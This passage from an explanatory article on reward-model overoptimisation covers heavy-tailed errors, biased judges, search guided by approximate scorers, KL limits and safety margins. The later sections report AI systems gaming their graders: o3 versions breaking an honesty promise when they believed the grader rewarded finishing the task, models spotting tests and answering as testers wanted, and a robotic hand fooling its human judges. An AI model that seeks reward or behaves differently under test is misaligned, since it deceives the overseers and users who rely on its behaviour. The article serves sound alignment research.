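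The proof uses a new policy that makes extreme answers slightly more common. Suppose that under the starting policy an answer scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before, which adds about 15 to the average score. With $t=1{,}000$, 1% of answers score above $t$ and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.15 nats. With $t=100{,}000$, 0.01% do and the divergence is only 0.002 nats. If the starting policy's scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving 1% of the probability to scores above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000 nats.

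The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to raise both the score and the KL divergence. They are more concerned about a fixed KL cap, or a penalty that adjusts automatically to hold the divergence at a target. A policy at the cap can still score higher if its rare exploits become more extreme, and reducing some quality elsewhere can leave more KL divergence available for those exploits.

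Clipping the scores to a fixed range removes the heavy tail, but it can cause harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fall below the range.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models of the time, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normally distributed, while the larger one's were ambiguous. A search for strings that the larger model overrated found none useful to a policy, since using the best one 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

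These tests are mildly reassuring about those two models. A sample of 16,000 can't reveal errors that occur once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. To assess a current reward model, a developer would have to repeat the tests on it.

### Declines without heavy tails

If real reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must have caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. They therefore suspect that the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiments depended on quality.

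An example adapted from their paper shows how this can happen. Answer quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly when their quality is more than one standard deviation from the average. Its scores for all other answers contain noise with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. The table gives the average quality of the answers that score above a cut-off.

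| Cut-off | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Many of the selected answers are excellent when the cut-off is low, but nearly all are ordinary answers with lucky errors when it is high, because luck produces a score of 3 much more often than true quality does. At much higher cut-offs, the average true quality of the selected answers slowly recovers towards 1, not to zero as the paper states, but never goes above 1 however high the scores become.

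A judge with no random error can also cause a decline if it scores answers against the wrong target. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a model simple enough to solve with equations. A predictor draws $k$ numerical answers to a question from a normal distribution. A judge scores each answer by its closeness to the judge's own estimate of the correct answer, and the system favours answers with high scores.

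Suppose the predictor's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the truth is 1, and the judge's estimate of it is 3. The system always returns the answer closest to 3.

| Samples | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 |

The first few samples help because the judge prefers higher answers, and the predictor's answers are too low on average. Later samples overshoot the truth. In this one-question case, with a predictor whose answers have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the error eventually rises with more samples if

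$$(\text{judge's target}-\text{truth})\,(\text{judge's target}-m)>\frac{s^2}{2}$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 6, above the threshold of 0.5. If the judge's target were 1.2, the left-hand side would be 0.24, and more samples would keep reducing the error towards 0.04. A judge whose target lies between the predictor's average and the truth always passes the test, because the left-hand side is then negative.

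Halder and Pehlevan reach the same general conclusion in their full model, which averages over many questions. More samples always help if the judge is nearly right, but if it is badly mistaken, some finite number of samples is best. They also found that choosing an answer at random, with a preference for high scores, can work better than always taking the top-scoring answer. That preference should be stronger when the judge is better. Because a slightly mistaken judge can offset the predictor's own bias, the best judge for selecting answers is generally not one that matches the truth exactly. With a perfect judge, the error in best-of-$k$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k^2$.

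In a test of these predictions, two small language models answered GSM8K problems and other models scored the answers. The test again showed an optimal number of samples and an optimal degree of randomness.

A rise followed by a fall can come from heavy-tailed errors, which call for limits on extreme scores; from errors that depend on quality, which call for more comparisons of the answers that the policy now favours; or from a judge with the wrong target, which calls for different labels. The developer has to read the overrated answers to find out which cause applies.

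### When an approximate scorer can guide a search

A reward model can also guide the policy as it writes a single answer. In sequential Monte Carlo, the policy writes many partial answers in parallel. After each step, such as a sentence, a reward model scores them, and the system copies the promising ones and drops the weak ones. Small scoring errors could easily build up over a long answer.

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) worked out how accurate the scores must be. They measure accuracy by the Bellman error, the mismatch between a partial answer's score and the average score of its possible next steps. If a partial answer scores 0.60 and its next steps average 0.66, the two differ by a factor of 1.1, so the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

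For an answer with $T$ steps, they proved that the cost of any search method in the worst case grows at least as fast as

$$(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 570 for 100 steps and $4\times10^{27}$ for 1,000 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/T$, the factor stays below 2 for answers of any length, and sequential Monte Carlo then needs computation that grows only polynomially in $T$. The scorer's error must therefore fall by a factor of ten when answers have ten times as many steps.

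The theorem's guarantee requires far more partial answers than is practical. Suppose an answer has 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and no single step changes the score by more than a factor of two. The theorem then requires about 12 million partial answers in parallel to get within 10% of the intended distribution of answers, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

Zhu and Lu treat the score of the finished answer as the true goal, so their theorem covers only mistakes in judging partial answers. If the final score is itself a flawed proxy, an efficient search will also be efficient at finding answers that the score overrates.

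### From gold scores to what people want

The gold model in an overoptimisation experiment stands in for people's judgements, which in turn stand in for what people actually want. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup measures only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the further mismatch that arises when labellers choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted. They cite an early experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Using human judges instead of a gold model would not have exposed this, because the hand's behaviour had fooled the human judges.

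A modest amount of such error can move the peak a long way. In the invented best-of-n case, the gold reward is $d\,(1-0.2d)$, which peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. If the labels overrate optimised answers by $0.1d^2$, true quality is $d\,(1-0.3d)$, which peaks at 0.83 with about 43 samples. By 1,400 samples, where the gold reward peaks, true quality has fallen to 0.63.

To detect this kind of error, a developer needs evidence the labellers didn't have, such as the result of running a program, an expert's check of the sources, or a user's experience a week later.

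### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, not how extensively the optimiser has searched for flaws in the reward model. A limit in nats for best-of-n therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues add that a very small change in the right place could greatly alter a policy's behaviour.

Averaging over prompts hides such small changes. Suppose a policy changes its behaviour on only one prompt in 10,000, where it now always gives an answer that previously had probability $e^{-50}$. The average KL divergence is then 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the figure for best-of-4.

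Even for a single method, a limit in nats applies only to similar training. A different learning rate, penalty or mix of prompts could produce different changes in the policy at the same KL. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

### Policies that model their grader

A scaling law for overoptimisation assumes that the policy keeps responding to training in the same way. Gao and colleagues did not account for adversarial Goodhart because their models were too weak for it, and they warned that their laws might break down once models became capable of it.

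More recent models do reason about their graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

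A model that serves the grader behaves the same as one that serves its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The team therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two goals. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so they gave the copies no AI behaviour to imitate.

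The test task forced a choice between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the work.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing (%) | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

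The team found a similar trend in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no change. To check the method, the team applied it to three models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party each time.

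This grader was an automatic code checker, not a learned reward model, so the study doesn't measure overoptimisation directly. But it suggests a way an overoptimisation curve could be misleading. The curve plots quality as a function of distance alone, but a reward-seeking policy's quality also depends on who it believes is judging. Such a policy might answer honestly when prompts look like a test and behave differently in use, which would make the gold scores from the test too high. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a question about graders as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

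*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find it. This makes the general claim less certain, but one small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result.

The variety of training tasks may explain why some runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward is more likely to dominate as training becomes more diverse, because it works in every environment while a narrow habit works in only a few. With enough diversity, such reasoning dominates by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start. If real training behaves like this, small experiments on one kind of task could miss reward-seeking that appears in a large, varied run.

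Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers can use it to test arguments like the one about diversity. Developers could eventually use it to detect that a policy is starting to respond to its grader in a new way, which a curve of average quality can't show.

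### Using a curve as a safety margin

A developer could treat the estimated peak as a limit and stop well before it. The best argument for stopping early is that it gives up little of the gain, because the curves are flat near the top. Stopping at half the distance to the peak uses a quarter of the KL divergence and keeps 75% of the peak gain under the best-of-n formula, or 85% under the reinforcement learning formula.

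| Invented case | At the peak | At half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1,400 samples, gain of 1.25 | 12 samples, gain of 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 nats, gain of 1.79 | 5 nats, gain of 1.52 |

The margin also allows for a fair amount of error in the fit. The true $\beta$ could be twice the estimate in the best-of-n case, or 38% above it in the reinforcement learning case, before the limit went past the true peak. The best-of-n limit of 12 samples would be safe even in the example with misleading labels, where true quality peaked at 43 samples. The best-of-n formula has also correctly predicted one result in advance.

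The argument against relying on the margin is that it protects only against errors in the constants, while the worst failures follow a different curve. With heavy-tailed errors in the reward model, no KL limit is small enough to guarantee safety. A policy that starts to model its grader may depart from the trend at any KL distance. The curve also describes average quality, so a policy could improve its answers to 9,999 prompts, do serious harm on one, and still appear well short of its peak.

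These objections apply much more strongly to reinforcement learning than to best-of-n. Choosing the best of 12 answers can't make any answer more than 12 times as likely as under the starting policy. If that policy writes a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, the selected answers will be dangerous at most 12 times in a million, however much the reward model overrates them. Reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of 5 nats has no such ceiling, since all of the divergence could come from a few prompts.

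A margin is therefore a reasonable way to protect ordinary quality, where mistakes do little harm and users will notice them. Where a single bad answer could do serious harm, a developer using reinforcement learning needs a separate limit on that harm, such as an output filter or a restriction on what the policy can do, and shouldn't relax that limit just because the predicted peak is far away.
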